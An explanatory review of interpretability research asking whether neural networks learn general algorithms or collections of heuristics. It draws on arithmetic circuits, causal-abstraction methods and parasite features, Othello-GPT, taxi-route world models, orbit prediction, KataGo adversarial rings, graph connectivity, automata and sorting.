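The formula suggests an algorithm with two intermediate values, the power $B^D$ and the quotient $N/B^D$. Three ten-layer networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base that were not in the training data. Probes at the token for $D$ could read both values, explaining practically all the variation in the power and 96% in the quotient. A linear function of $N$, $B$ and $D$ explained only 25% and 50%, respectively.

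Reading these values with a probe doesn't by itself show that the network learned the algorithm. When Darade and Thorat repeated the test on networks with random weights, probes could read some of these values nearly as well as in trained networks. A readable value may therefore come from the way the network mixes its inputs, even before training.

The researchers next stopped the positions that produce the answer from reading the $D$ token. Doing this in all ten layers cut accuracy to 32%, so the networks need this connection. Doing it only in the last six layers left accuracy at 99.75%.

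To find out what the connection carries, the researchers replaced what the answer positions read from the $D$ token with what they would have read there on another problem. If the connection carried the quotient, the swap should affect the answer whenever the two problems had different quotients. The networks gave the original answer every time when the problems differed only in $N$ or only in $B$, but gave the other problem's answer in 99.84% of cases when they differed only in $D$. The connection therefore carries the requested digit position. Probes can also read the quotient at the $D$ token, but the quotient has no effect on the answer through this connection.

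A circuit reduced to about a fifth of the candidate attention connections still got 93.4% of answers right. There, $N$, $B$ and $D$ reach the answer positions by mostly separate routes. Darade and Thorat did not work out how the networks combine them at those positions, so this last step could still be a form of arithmetic. Their result counts against one version of the algorithm, in which the network computes the quotient first and then passes it on, but it is not evidence that the networks use heuristics.

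### Swapping a carry

*Causal abstraction* formally defines the fourth kind of evidence. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if researchers can match the algorithm's variables to parts of the network's activity such that changing a variable has the same effect on the output as changing the matching activity.

Researchers use *interchange interventions* to test whether a network follows a given algorithm. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, illustrates them with the carry in column addition. The carry is 1 for 17 + 25, which gives 42, and 0 for 30 + 47. If the algorithm runs on 17 + 25 but takes its carry from 30 + 47, it gives 32. Researchers can make the same swap in the network by patching the activations thought to represent the carry from the second sum into the first. If the network also answers 32, this supports the match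 between network and algorithm. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps in which the two give the same answer.

The carry may not correspond to any single neuron. *Distributed alignment search* therefore looks for it in combinations of neurons. It learns a rotation, which describes the network's state with a new set of coordinates, and tries to make one or more of these coordinates behave like the carry. With one coordinate, the swap is

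$$h' = h_b + \big(v \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\,v.$$

Here $h_b$ is the state for the first sum, $h_s$ is the state for the second, and $v$ is a vector of length 1. The search adjusts $v$, but not the network's weights, until the swaps produce the algorithm's answers as often as possible. Researchers then test $v$ on new pairs of sums.

Mueller and colleagues found only a partial match for the carry. Accuracy at the best layer was 65% in Llama 3.1 8B and 35% in Gemma 2 2B, even though they used only sums that the models got right. On multiple-choice science questions, the same method reached 84% in Llama for the position of the right option and 99% for the option itself. More flexible searches have not helped with the carry so far. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such search raised the best score for identifying a city's country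 from 64% to 79% in Llama but left the carry score at 65%.

Llama may have no separate carry for small sums, since it can combine a rough estimate of the sum with an exact last digit. Or it may represent the carry in a form these searches cannot isolate.

Network activity that perfectly matches a variable in an algorithm can still be a collection of facts about particular inputs, which is closer to memorisation than to an algorithm. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced the method, reports a perfect match for a variable representing whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "animal". But the matching activity broke down into parts that identified the individual words. The activity matching a variable for whether two objects are equal did not break down in this way.

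### Parasite features

An alignment search can also find a variable that the model never uses. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens when a model's activity has two unrelated directions, one that detects a property of the input and another that steers the output. A search can combine them into a *parasite feature*, which makes the property seem to control the output.

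Their first example is deliberately absurd. English verbs don't depend on the gender of their subject, so a language model should continue both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". Yet a search in Pythia-1B found activity that seemed to make the model use plural verbs for women. Copying that activity from a sentence about a woman into one about a man made "are" more likely.

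The researchers used a slightly more flexible map than a rotation, which could also stretch two of the coordinates. The swap then becomes

$$h' = h_b + \big(r \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\,w, \qquad r \cdot w = 1,$$

so the map can read along one direction, $r$, and write along another, $w$.

Suppose a model's state has two coordinates. The first is 1 if the units digits produce a carry and −1 if they don't, but it has no effect on the answer. The second is 0 on ordinary sums, and pushing it down to −2 lowers the answer by 10. Let $r = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. The state is (1, 0) for 27 + 64, which has a carry, and (−1, 0) for 18 + 11, which doesn't. Going from the first state to the second changes the value along $r$ by −2, so the swap adds −2 times $w$ to (1, 0), which gives (−1, −2). The answer falls from 91 to 81, as if the swap had removed a carry. But the model does not use the first coordinate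 to calculate its answer. The drop comes from the second coordinate, which stays at 0 on ordinary sums with or without a carry.

A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, so in this example it could move the second coordinate no further than −1. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that rotations can also find parasite features, but only under stricter conditions. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations linked gender to verbs about as well as the more flexible maps did.

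The researchers then tested the carry in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the search on 34,400 pairs of two-digit sums and evaluated it on 1,000. Rotations did not reliably isolate a carry. The more flexible map produced the predicted changes much more often, especially at layer 20, and could turn 91 into 81 as in the example.

Further checks at that layer suggest that the map had found a parasite feature. The researchers moved the model's state in the two coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry lay on opposite sides of one diagonal, while the answer rose or fell by 10 along the other. All ordinary sums lay in the region where the answer did not change. When the researchers repeated this for a real feature, whether a subject is singular or plural, ordinary sentences lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs.

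Removing the two coordinates lowered Llama's accuracy on two-digit addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of coordinates left it at about 99.1%. Llama's accuracy therefore hardly depends on the two coordinates, although other components might have compensated for their removal.

In the most convincing check, the researchers trained the map to change the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10, and it succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number. With 7, for example, removing the carry from 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 84. No sensible method of addition has a carry worth 7, so the map's success with 10 is poor evidence that Llama has a carry worth 10. Llama could still represent a carry in another form.

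Researchers disagree about when such interventions are misleading. Earlier critics objected to swaps that use directions a model normally ignores, and defenders replied that a real variable can overlap with such directions. Sutter, Yao and colleagues raise a different objection, that both directions in a parasite feature may have normal uses unrelated to each other. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines a related problem, in which a swap activates normally inactive directions.

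These results are also relevant to the evidence for a shared addition procedure in Llama, because Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search too. They also found that switching off the 28 shared neurons reduced accuracy on all four tasks, so their evidence does not come from the search alone.

### When several explanations fit

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, if the map between the network's states and the algorithm's variables can be as flexible as needed. The main assumptions are that every layer keeps all the information in the input and that, for each possible answer, every layer has some state that leads to it. A flexible enough map can then compute the algorithm's variables from the input information, even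 if the network doesn't, and choose a state that gives the required answer.

The researchers also saw this in practice. They used sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". Their algorithm had a single variable for the order in which the names appear. Flexible maps matched this algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

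Limiting the search to linear maps therefore helps, but it assumes that the network represents its variables linearly, and the limited search cannot test that assumption.

Testing a map on unfamiliar inputs exposes some false matches. The flexible maps failed when the test sentences contained names that were not in their training data. Parasite features can still pass such a test. In another experiment, Sutter, Yao and colleagues linked a sentence's topic (food or entertainment) to whether Llama called its sentiment positive or negative. The link still worked with nouns and adjectives that were not used in the search.

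Several explanations can fit even when researchers check every possibility. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and they could interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates in 536 ways on average. They also tested two algorithms for XOR and found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each.

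Larger networks had more explanations, and those with five neurons per hidden layer had a median of 910,000 circuit interpretations. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, which suggests that networks trained on many tasks may have fewer competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why.

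The choice between a bag of heuristics and an algorithm matters if the two explanations predict different answers on new inputs. Having multiple explanations is not always a problem, because two circuits may be equally useful for predicting or controlling a network's outputs.

### Applying the same tests to heuristics

Claims about bags of heuristics face similar problems. Nikankin and colleagues first found a circuit and then interpreted its neurons, an approach that gave hundreds of interpretations per circuit in the XOR network. They also based their rule types on plots of the neurons, so the share of neurons that fit a rule partly reflects how they chose the rules. A useful control would be to apply the same rules and match threshold of 0.6 to a network whose algorithm researchers already know. If most of its neurons also fit a rule, such fits would not be evidence against an algorithm.

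A network built to do column addition could fail this control. Suppose each column has a separate neuron for each of the 200 combinations of two digits and an incoming carry. Every neuron would fit a digit-pattern rule, such as 2 and 6 with a carry in the tens column. Switching off the neurons that match a particular sum would ruin the answer, but switching off the same number of other neurons would not. The labels and the knockout experiments would both suggest a bag of heuristics. To recognise the algorithm, researchers would have to notice that each column passes a carry to the next.

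Researchers can also miss a variable if they study neurons one at a time. Suppose one neuron's activity is $s + c$ and another's is $s - c$, where $s$ is the rough size of the sum and $c$ is the carry. If $s$ varies much more than $c$, both neurons will look like range heuristics, but half the difference between their activities is the carry. In one set of experiments by Sutter, Minder and colleagues, maps that matched variables to individual neurons generally performed worst.

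Changing the unit of analysis does not always help. Sparse autoencoders, for example, are networks that rewrite a model's activity as a larger set of features, which researchers hope are easier to interpret. Mueller and colleagues found that these features were no better than the original coordinates of the model's activity for locating variables.

### Experiments that would separate the two accounts

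Researchers could compare the two accounts directly by turning each into a program that predicts the activity of every important neuron, then replacing the real activity with the predictions and measuring how well the model still adds. Kantamneni and Tegmark did this with waves in GPT-J, and doing the same with rules such as "the result ends in 8" would show which description captures more of the computation. Both programs would need a similar number of adjustable values, because a more flexible description can fit better without being more accurate. Researchers should also test whether each program predicts which wrong answers the model gives, since both accounts predict mostly right answers on easy sums.

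Another test is to switch off two groups of neurons separately and then together. Suppose switching off either group lowers the logit of the right answer by 2. If the groups are separate heuristics that each add to the logit, switching off both should lower it by about 4. If one group computes a carry and the other only passes it on, switching off both should lower it by about 2, because the second group has nothing to pass on once the first is off. This test can detect an algorithm that works in stages, but not all algorithms do. In the Clock algorithm, for example, the circles contribute separately to the logits, as separate heuristics would.

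A proposed carry should also pass stricter tests than a swap. The same activity should work for new numbers and formats without training the map further, and removing it should cause errors in sums with carries. The search should fail when researchers look for a carry worth 7 or search a network with random weights. A parasite feature is unlikely to pass all these tests.

For small networks, researchers can also control the training data. They could use numbers of a fixed length, with one token per digit, and leave out every sum in which a carry passes through three or more columns that add up to 9. The omitted sums would test the carry rule without introducing new tokens or longer numbers. A network that solved them would probably have a general rule for carries, since rules that check only one or two columns would fail. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the training examples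 would not have required the network to learn the full rule.

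## Do networks also use heuristics outside arithmetic?

Board games have exact rules, as arithmetic does, so researchers can compare a network's internal record of the board with the real one, square by square. The best-known network studied this way is Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer with 25 million parameters that predicts legal moves in Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and all trapped discs then change colour.

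Othello-GPT's input is a list of moves, with one token per square, and doesn't include the board or the rules. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, chose Othello partly because it has far too many possible games for a network to memorise. Yet after the network is trained on random legal games, its top prediction is illegal only about once in 10,000 moves.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

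Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activity. The probes misread 26.2% of squares in a network with random weights but only 1.7% in the trained one. When the researchers edited the activity so that the probes read a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. This is evidence that the network uses the board state encoded in its activity to predict moves.

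Those probes were non-linear, but Nanda showed in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that simpler linear probes work if they label discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, explain that these labels suit the network because it predicts moves for both colours in turn, and whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player making it.

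Hazineh and colleagues also found linear information about the board in a network with one layer and one attention head, which still played relatively well. Such a network has too few layers to replay a game one move at a time. Finding the board in a network's activations therefore does not indicate that the network computes it by processing the moves in order.

### Rules for small parts of the board

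The 2024 report whose reader proposed the parallel adder examined how Othello-GPT computes the state of the board. The researchers found that the network uses a fairly simple method to decide whether a square is occupied. Neurons in the first layer detect the latest move, and attention heads bring in the earlier ones. Deciding who owns a disc is harder, because a disc can change colour many times. They concluded that the network does this by adding up many independent rules, each tied to a small part of the board.

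The team's working note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, traces one of these rules. If a player has just taken A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours". In the note's notation, A4 to D4 run down a column from the edge of the board. Any discs the move flips belong to the player who took A4, who is the opponent of the player about to move.

A first-layer neuron that detects A4 activates a second-layer neuron, which writes "yours" for the three squares. Another first-layer neuron can block this, but if B4 was played earlier, three attention heads bring that information forward and switch the blocking neuron off. The note does not trace the matching check for C4.

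The rule is often wrong, because taking A4 may flip discs in other directions and leave this column alone. In 13 of the 50 test games, the move left B4 or C4 unchanged. In six of these games, one of the squares was empty and the second-layer neuron stayed inactive, as the rule requires. In the other seven, the neuron activated by mistake, and later layers corrected the result by the fifth layer. In the one case the team measured, the rule accounted for only 20% to 25% of the change in the network's record of C4. Much of the rest came from other neurons that affect the same column.

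Later layers compute which moves are legal from the board. A move is legal when it traps a line of discs, and 1,036 different patterns allow this. The team found 610 neurons that detect one or more of these patterns for a single square almost perfectly. Switching off such a neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average, which is consistent with many neurons supporting each move. In the last layer, switching one off raised the probability by 15%. The team suspects that these last-layer neurons lower the probability of legal moves to keep them equally likely, as they were in the random training games. Other neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played, which is useful because corners are rarely available early in a game.

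One sentence can describe all 1,036 patterns: they are the lines of every length that fits on the board, starting from each square and running in each of the eight directions. By the uniformity criterion, a complete set of pattern neurons could therefore count as the rules of Othello running in parallel. The ownership rules are harder to compress. The rule for A4 does not apply elsewhere on the board, and it makes errors that other parts of the network have to correct.

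The researchers presented the bag of heuristics as their best guess and could not rule out that the network also contains a succinct algorithm. They warned that Othello-GPT may be much larger than the game requires, which would let it store more heuristics than a typical language model could.

### Would a more general method fit?

Another reader of the report questioned whether a transformer of this size could do much better. To work out which discs a move flips, a program needs the board as it stood before that move. If Othello-GPT finishes its board in layer 5, layer 6 can use the finished boards from earlier moves, but by then layer 5 has already produced the current board. Earlier layers have to use unfinished boards that are only probably right. A rule that applied anywhere on the board might not save anything, since the network would have to repeat the check for every location within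 one forward pass. If this argument is right, the piecemeal method is close to the best that the architecture allows, so its use gives little evidence about which methods training favors.

*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, gives a more general account of one part of the computation, in which attention heads copy each disc's colour from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. This account matched the output of the attention layers for 82% of occupied squares, and for up to 97% at some layers and positions.

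The thesis then tested whether individual neurons carry out the flips. Each proposed rule specified a disc at the end of a line, a direction and the number of discs to flip. For each move, the experiment kept only the neurons that matched the rules for that move and replaced the rest with their averages. This predicted flips no better than replacing every neuron with its average, except in later layers, where many neurons were kept. The write-up describes this as mild evidence against individually interpretable neurons, with the caveats that the experiment tested only one set of rules and that the code may contain an error. The network could still flip discs using separate rules if each rule is spread over several neurons.

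The evidence that networks represent the board itself is stronger. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The models learned similar features of the board, which Yuan and Søgaard could match to the real board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples. But this doesn't show how each model computes the features, because a network can build an accurate representation of the board from many narrow rules.

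### Testing for a consistent map

Making legal moves is weak evidence that a network keeps track of the world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time.

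They therefore designed two stricter tests. The first checks whether a network accepts the same continuations after two sequences of moves that lead to the same state. The second checks whether it accepts some continuations after one sequence but not the other when the two lead to different states. They applied both tests to transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route gave the start, the destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southwest". They also tested two Othello networks from Li and colleagues. In a further test, they replaced 10% of each network's moves with random legal ones and checked whether it could still finish without an illegal move.

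| Training data | Same state, same continuations | Different states told apart | Valid with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi: shortest routes | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Taxi: random walks | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Othello: championship games | 0% | 27% | 5% |
| Othello: synthetic games | 98% | 100% | 97% |

All four networks almost always predict legal moves under normal conditions. The network trained on synthetic games also passes the stricter tests, even though the 2024 team found a bag of heuristics in the same kind of network. Consistent behaviour therefore does not rule out a mechanism made of separate heuristics.

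The taxi networks did worse. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the random-walk network's routes. The map contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers across the city. When they instead used correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate, the map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network had not learned a coherent map.

### An accurate map behind bad routes

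Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas looked inside the random-walk network and found an accurate map (*World Modeling in Transformers*, 2026). For 99.6% of intersections, they could use the network's activity to tell when the taxi was there, and they were right at least 90% of the time.

The researchers then edited the taxi's position by subtracting the activity pattern for its current intersection and adding the pattern for an intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 test cases, the network chose the turn that led to the destination from the new position. It did so in 8% of cases with random patterns and never without an edit. The network also represents streets. When the researchers inserted the pattern for an intersection and gave the network a turn, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew more than any other intersection's pattern for 76.6% of streets.

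The bad routes came mainly from the network losing track of its position on the map. It stores patterns for thousands of intersections in a small space, so they overlap. The pattern for the true position weakens on long rides when the destination is still far away, a situation that was very rare in training. The pattern for another intersection can then outweigh it and favour a turn that is illegal at the real one. Strengthening the correct pattern after every move raised the share of rides without illegal turns from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the score for accepting the same continuations from 52% to 69%. Beckmann and colleagues also checked 146 pairs of routes from that test and found that the network placed both routes at the correct intersection in every pair, including the 94 that failed.

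Any navigator has to store thousands of separate facts about Manhattan, because the street plan has no short description. The network's method is still closer to a single procedure than to a bag of heuristics, because it uses the same representation of position on every ride. The original conclusion is better supported for the networks trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes. In those networks, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% to 17% of intersections.

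Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns, so many of the mix-ups do no harm. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, had reported something similar in Othello. When they trained networks to predict the whole board, the predicted board often contained errors but still had exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

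The main experiment by Vafa and colleagues in 2025 tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law of gravitation,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $F$ is the force between two bodies, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It explained more than 99.99% of the variation in positions on new orbits.

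The researchers then trained the transformer further on examples of the force and searched for a short formula that matched its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities. The researchers concluded that the transformer relies on piecemeal heuristics. However, a formula search returns something even when predictions are mostly noise, so the results show that the network did not extrapolate by Newton's law, but not that it contains five separate rules.

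In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the failure to the input format. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 tokens, and nothing in the input showed which tokens stood for neighbouring places. They trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, with some noise added to make long predictions more stable. When a network could use 100 positions, probes read the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2 \approx 0.998$, where 1 is perfect) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it could use only two, the probes read the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

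Before Newton, the astronomer Johannes Kepler predicted orbits by fitting an ellipse and continuing along it. This procedure works for elliptical orbits in general, and the networks with longer inputs also made more accurate predictions. A network could therefore fail a test for Newton's law because it has learned a different procedure. Liu and colleagues did not show that the original network had done so, and their probes show only which quantities can be read from a network. Every star in their simulations also had the same mass, so the force depended only on position.

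### Rings of stones in Go

Even extremely strong Go programs can have a simple weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, a program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. The attack works even when KataGo examines up to 10 million positions per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

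KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 65% of games against the version from December 2023. The developers added more positions in February 2024, but another attacker, using a larger, oblong ring, won 56% of games against the May version, which examined 65,536 positions per move. This win rate was lower than against the original program, so the extra training reduced the weakness but did not remove it.

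A bag of heuristics would explain this pattern if each round of training added rules only for the rings in that round. Some transformers make a comparable mistake when they use the number of links at each point to predict whether two points in a network are connected. But a general procedure with one flaw could fail in the same way. Suppose KataGo's network counts the empty points around a group by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, that information could travel full circle, causing the network to count the same points twice and overestimate the group's safety. Game results cannot distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would have to edit the network's internal record of a group and see how the network's moves change, as Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi's position.

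## What makes training settle on heuristics?

Studying a finished network can reveal its mechanism, but not why training produced it. To find out why, researchers train many small networks on the same task and vary the training examples, the number of layers or the initial weights.

### Examples beyond a network's reach

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with links between some of them. Two nodes are connected if a path of links leads from one to the other. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) investigated why transformers judge whether nodes are connected by counting links instead of following paths. They trained two-layer transformers on random 20-node graphs in which each possible link had a probability of 0.08. Training used a billion graphs, once each, out of more than $10^{57}$ possible ones, so the transformers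 could not succeed by memorising answers.

On new random graphs, the transformers almost always got every pair of nodes right. But the share of graphs with no mistakes fell to nearly zero when each graph consisted of two separate chains of ten nodes, or two separate *cliques* of ten, in which every node links to every other node in its group. Changing the training settings or adding layers didn't help.

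Matrix powers give a general procedure for this task. Let $A$ be a matrix with a 1 for each pair of linked nodes and for each node paired with itself, and 0 everywhere else. An entry of $A^k$ is positive exactly when a path of at most $k$ links joins the two nodes, so a high enough power shows whether each pair is connected.

Ye and colleagues analysed how long a path a transformer can cover with this procedure, using a simplified version that has only attention layers and keeps each layer's output separate instead of adding it to the residual stream. With suitable weights, a layer that receives $A^m$ can multiply three copies of it to get $A^{3m}$, which triples the distance covered, so $L$ layers can cover paths of up to $3^L$ links.

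In a chain of ten nodes, the input $A$ joins node 1 only to node 2. The first layer of a two-layer model produces $A^3$, which joins node 1 to nodes 2, 3 and 4. The second layer produces $A^9$, which joins node 1 to nodes up to nine links away, so it reaches node 10 but would not reach an eleventh node.

The *diameter* of a graph is the greatest distance between any two connected nodes, measured along the shortest path. Ye and colleagues prove that an $L$-layer model with no negative weights always fails on some graph of diameter $3^L + 1$. The limit also held in experiments that allowed negative weights. Two-layer models were at least 99% accurate only for connected pairs up to 9 links apart, and three-layer models only for pairs up to 27 links apart. A standard two-layer transformer had the same limit as the simplified one. Two layers are therefore enough for the ten-node chains, whose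 ends are 9 links apart, and the original failure must have come from training.

### Why the heuristic survives training

In the trained models, the weights split into two parts. Each block of the weight matrix is approximately $pI + qJ$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, $J$ contains only ones, and training adjusts the numbers $p$ and $q$. When such a block combines two copies of $A$, it gives the attention scores

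$$A(pI + qJ)A = pA^2 + q\,dd^{\top},$$

where $d$ lists the number of links at each node, plus one for the node itself. The first term is the start of the matrix procedure. The second is a heuristic that gives a pair a high score when both nodes have many links. This often works on random graphs, where well-linked nodes tend to belong to the same large cluster. In two cliques of ten, however, every pair gets the same product, 10 × 10 = 100, even if the nodes are in different cliques.

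Strengthening the heuristic changes the loss in proportion to

$$\sum_{\text{not connected}} D_{ij} \;-\; \sum_{\text{connected}} \frac{1-\phi_{ij}}{\phi_{ij}}\, D_{ij},$$

averaged over the training graphs. Here $D_{ij}$ is how much the heuristic raises the score of nodes $i$ and $j$, and $\phi_{ij}$ is the probability that the model gives to their being connected. If the result is positive, training weakens the heuristic.

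Suppose $D_{ij}$ is 1 for every pair. An unconnected pair then adds 1, while a connected pair that the model predicts with probability 0.99 subtracts only about 0.01. If all the connected pairs are close enough for the matrix procedure to reach, it soon predicts them well, and the unconnected pairs push the heuristic towards zero. But the procedure gives no score to a connected pair that is too far apart. If the model predicts such a pair with probability 0.05, the pair subtracts 19, which is more than 18 unconnected pairs add. Training then keeps the heuristic because it is the only part of the model that can help with distant pairs.

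A one-layer model behaved as this analysis predicts. In about the first 200 of 10,000 training steps, the procedure and heuristic parts of its weights both grew, since both help with easy pairs. After that, the procedure part kept growing, while the heuristic part shrank but did not disappear.

### Removing the hardest examples

Ye and colleagues fixed this by training the one-layer model only on graphs that it could solve by following paths. That procedure came to account for nearly all of the model's weights. They then trained standard two-layer transformers on 20-node graphs with diameters of at most 9. These transformers solved the separate chains on which the original ones had failed, and did better on the cliques.

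The training graphs must also be hard enough. One-layer models, which can cover three links, did best overall when the maximum diameter in training was 3. They handled only the shorter test chains when the maximum was 2, and struggled with both shorter and longer chains when it was 4. A few training graphs beyond the three-link limit did no harm. A model could still solve the chains perfectly if the procedure made up more than about 90% of its weights, measured by their squared size.

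This may explain why adding layers didn't help. A three-layer model can cover paths of up to 27 links, but the longest possible path in a 20-node graph has 19, so no training graph reaches the model's limit.

The proof that training removes the heuristic is less general than the experiments. It assumes that the weights are never negative, that the model treats all nodes alike, and that the unconnected pairs outweigh the connected ones in the formula above. The last condition depends on the model's predictions, so researchers cannot check it from the training data alone.

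*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves a related result for simplified transformers that write out their steps and receive a reward for the right final answer. Given enough easy examples, which start near the end of a chain, the model learns an efficient method for following chains, and this method also works on harder examples. Without easy examples, the model barely changes even after exponentially long training. In both studies, a network learns the procedure from examples where an early, limited version of that procedure already helps.

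### Exact shortcuts with missing pieces

A network with enough layers for an exact method may still learn only part of that method from its training data. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied this with finite automata, machines that have a fixed set of states and update their state by the same rule after each input. The simplest example tracks parity, which is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Its state flips with every 1 and stays the same with every 0.

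An automaton takes 100 steps to process 100 inputs, and a transformer with a few layers cannot imitate it one step at a time. Liu and colleagues prove that transformers can instead use a *shortcut*, an exact simulation in which the number of layers grows more slowly than the number of inputs. One shortcut works out how each pair of neighbouring inputs changes the state, then combines the pairs into groups of four, and so on. Seven rounds are enough for 100 inputs, because $2^7$ is 128.

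This method works for every finite automaton. Many automata have shallower shortcuts, with a fixed number of layers for inputs of any length. One layer is enough for parity, since attention can count the 1s and the MLP can determine whether the count is odd or even. The remaining automata have no fixed-depth shortcut unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a seemingly larger complexity class.

Training often finds accurate shortcuts. One study trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs reached more than 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. Individual runs were unstable, and some became less accurate with further training.

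The parity networks had low accuracy on sequences whose number of 1s had rarely or never appeared in training. In training, each input was equally likely to be 0 or 1, so most sequences contained about 50 ones, and fewer than one in 10,000 had under 30 or over 70. Accuracy fell when the researchers changed the proportion of 1s, and the networks also failed on longer sequences. A recurrent network, which processes one input at a time, made no errors in either test.

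Liu and colleagues suggest that the transformers count the 1s correctly but learn whether each count is odd or even only from examples. The counting step is general, but the last step works like a lookup table with missing entries. A heuristic-like failure can therefore come from a sound procedure if training does not cover all the values of an intermediate variable. The recurrent network avoids this problem because its only intermediate variable is a state with two values.

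In language models, a shallow rule can also become part of a more complicated procedure instead of competing with it. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes models that work out the result of a series of rearrangements. Some first determine whether the overall rearrangement is odd or even, which takes only a fixed number of layers. They then use a more general method of combining rearrangements to find the rest of the answer.

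### Two ways to sort a list

Networks with the same design and training data can also learn different mechanisms. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers. The models wrote the sorted list one number at a time, so at each step they had to find the next larger number in the input. They had one attention head per layer and no information about positions. The runs differed only in their random initial weights, and the trained models sorted lists of 16 perfectly.

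Gatmiry and colleagues then switched off the attention head in the second layer. Some models still sorted perfectly, while the accuracy of others fell to about zero. They call the first kind *single-stage* and the second *two-stage*. Only the two-stage models could sort much longer lists almost perfectly.

In a single-stage model, attention at each step covers about 3.6 numbers near the correct one on average, and the later MLP layers select among them. In a two-stage model, each layer's attention covers only about 1.5 numbers. The first layer can handle most cases where the next number is very close, and the second takes over as the gap grows. At intermediate gaps, the first layer also seems to set an upper limit for the second layer's search. In ordinary lists, the second layer attends most to the correct number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first.

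Close numbers matter because they become more common in longer lists. If a list contains $K$ different numbers from 1 to $N$, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is $(N+1)/(K+1)$. The chance that two neighbours differ by exactly 1 is $K/N$. For numbers up to 256, this gives:

| Numbers in the list | Average gap | Neighbours that differ by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% |
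| 128 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% |

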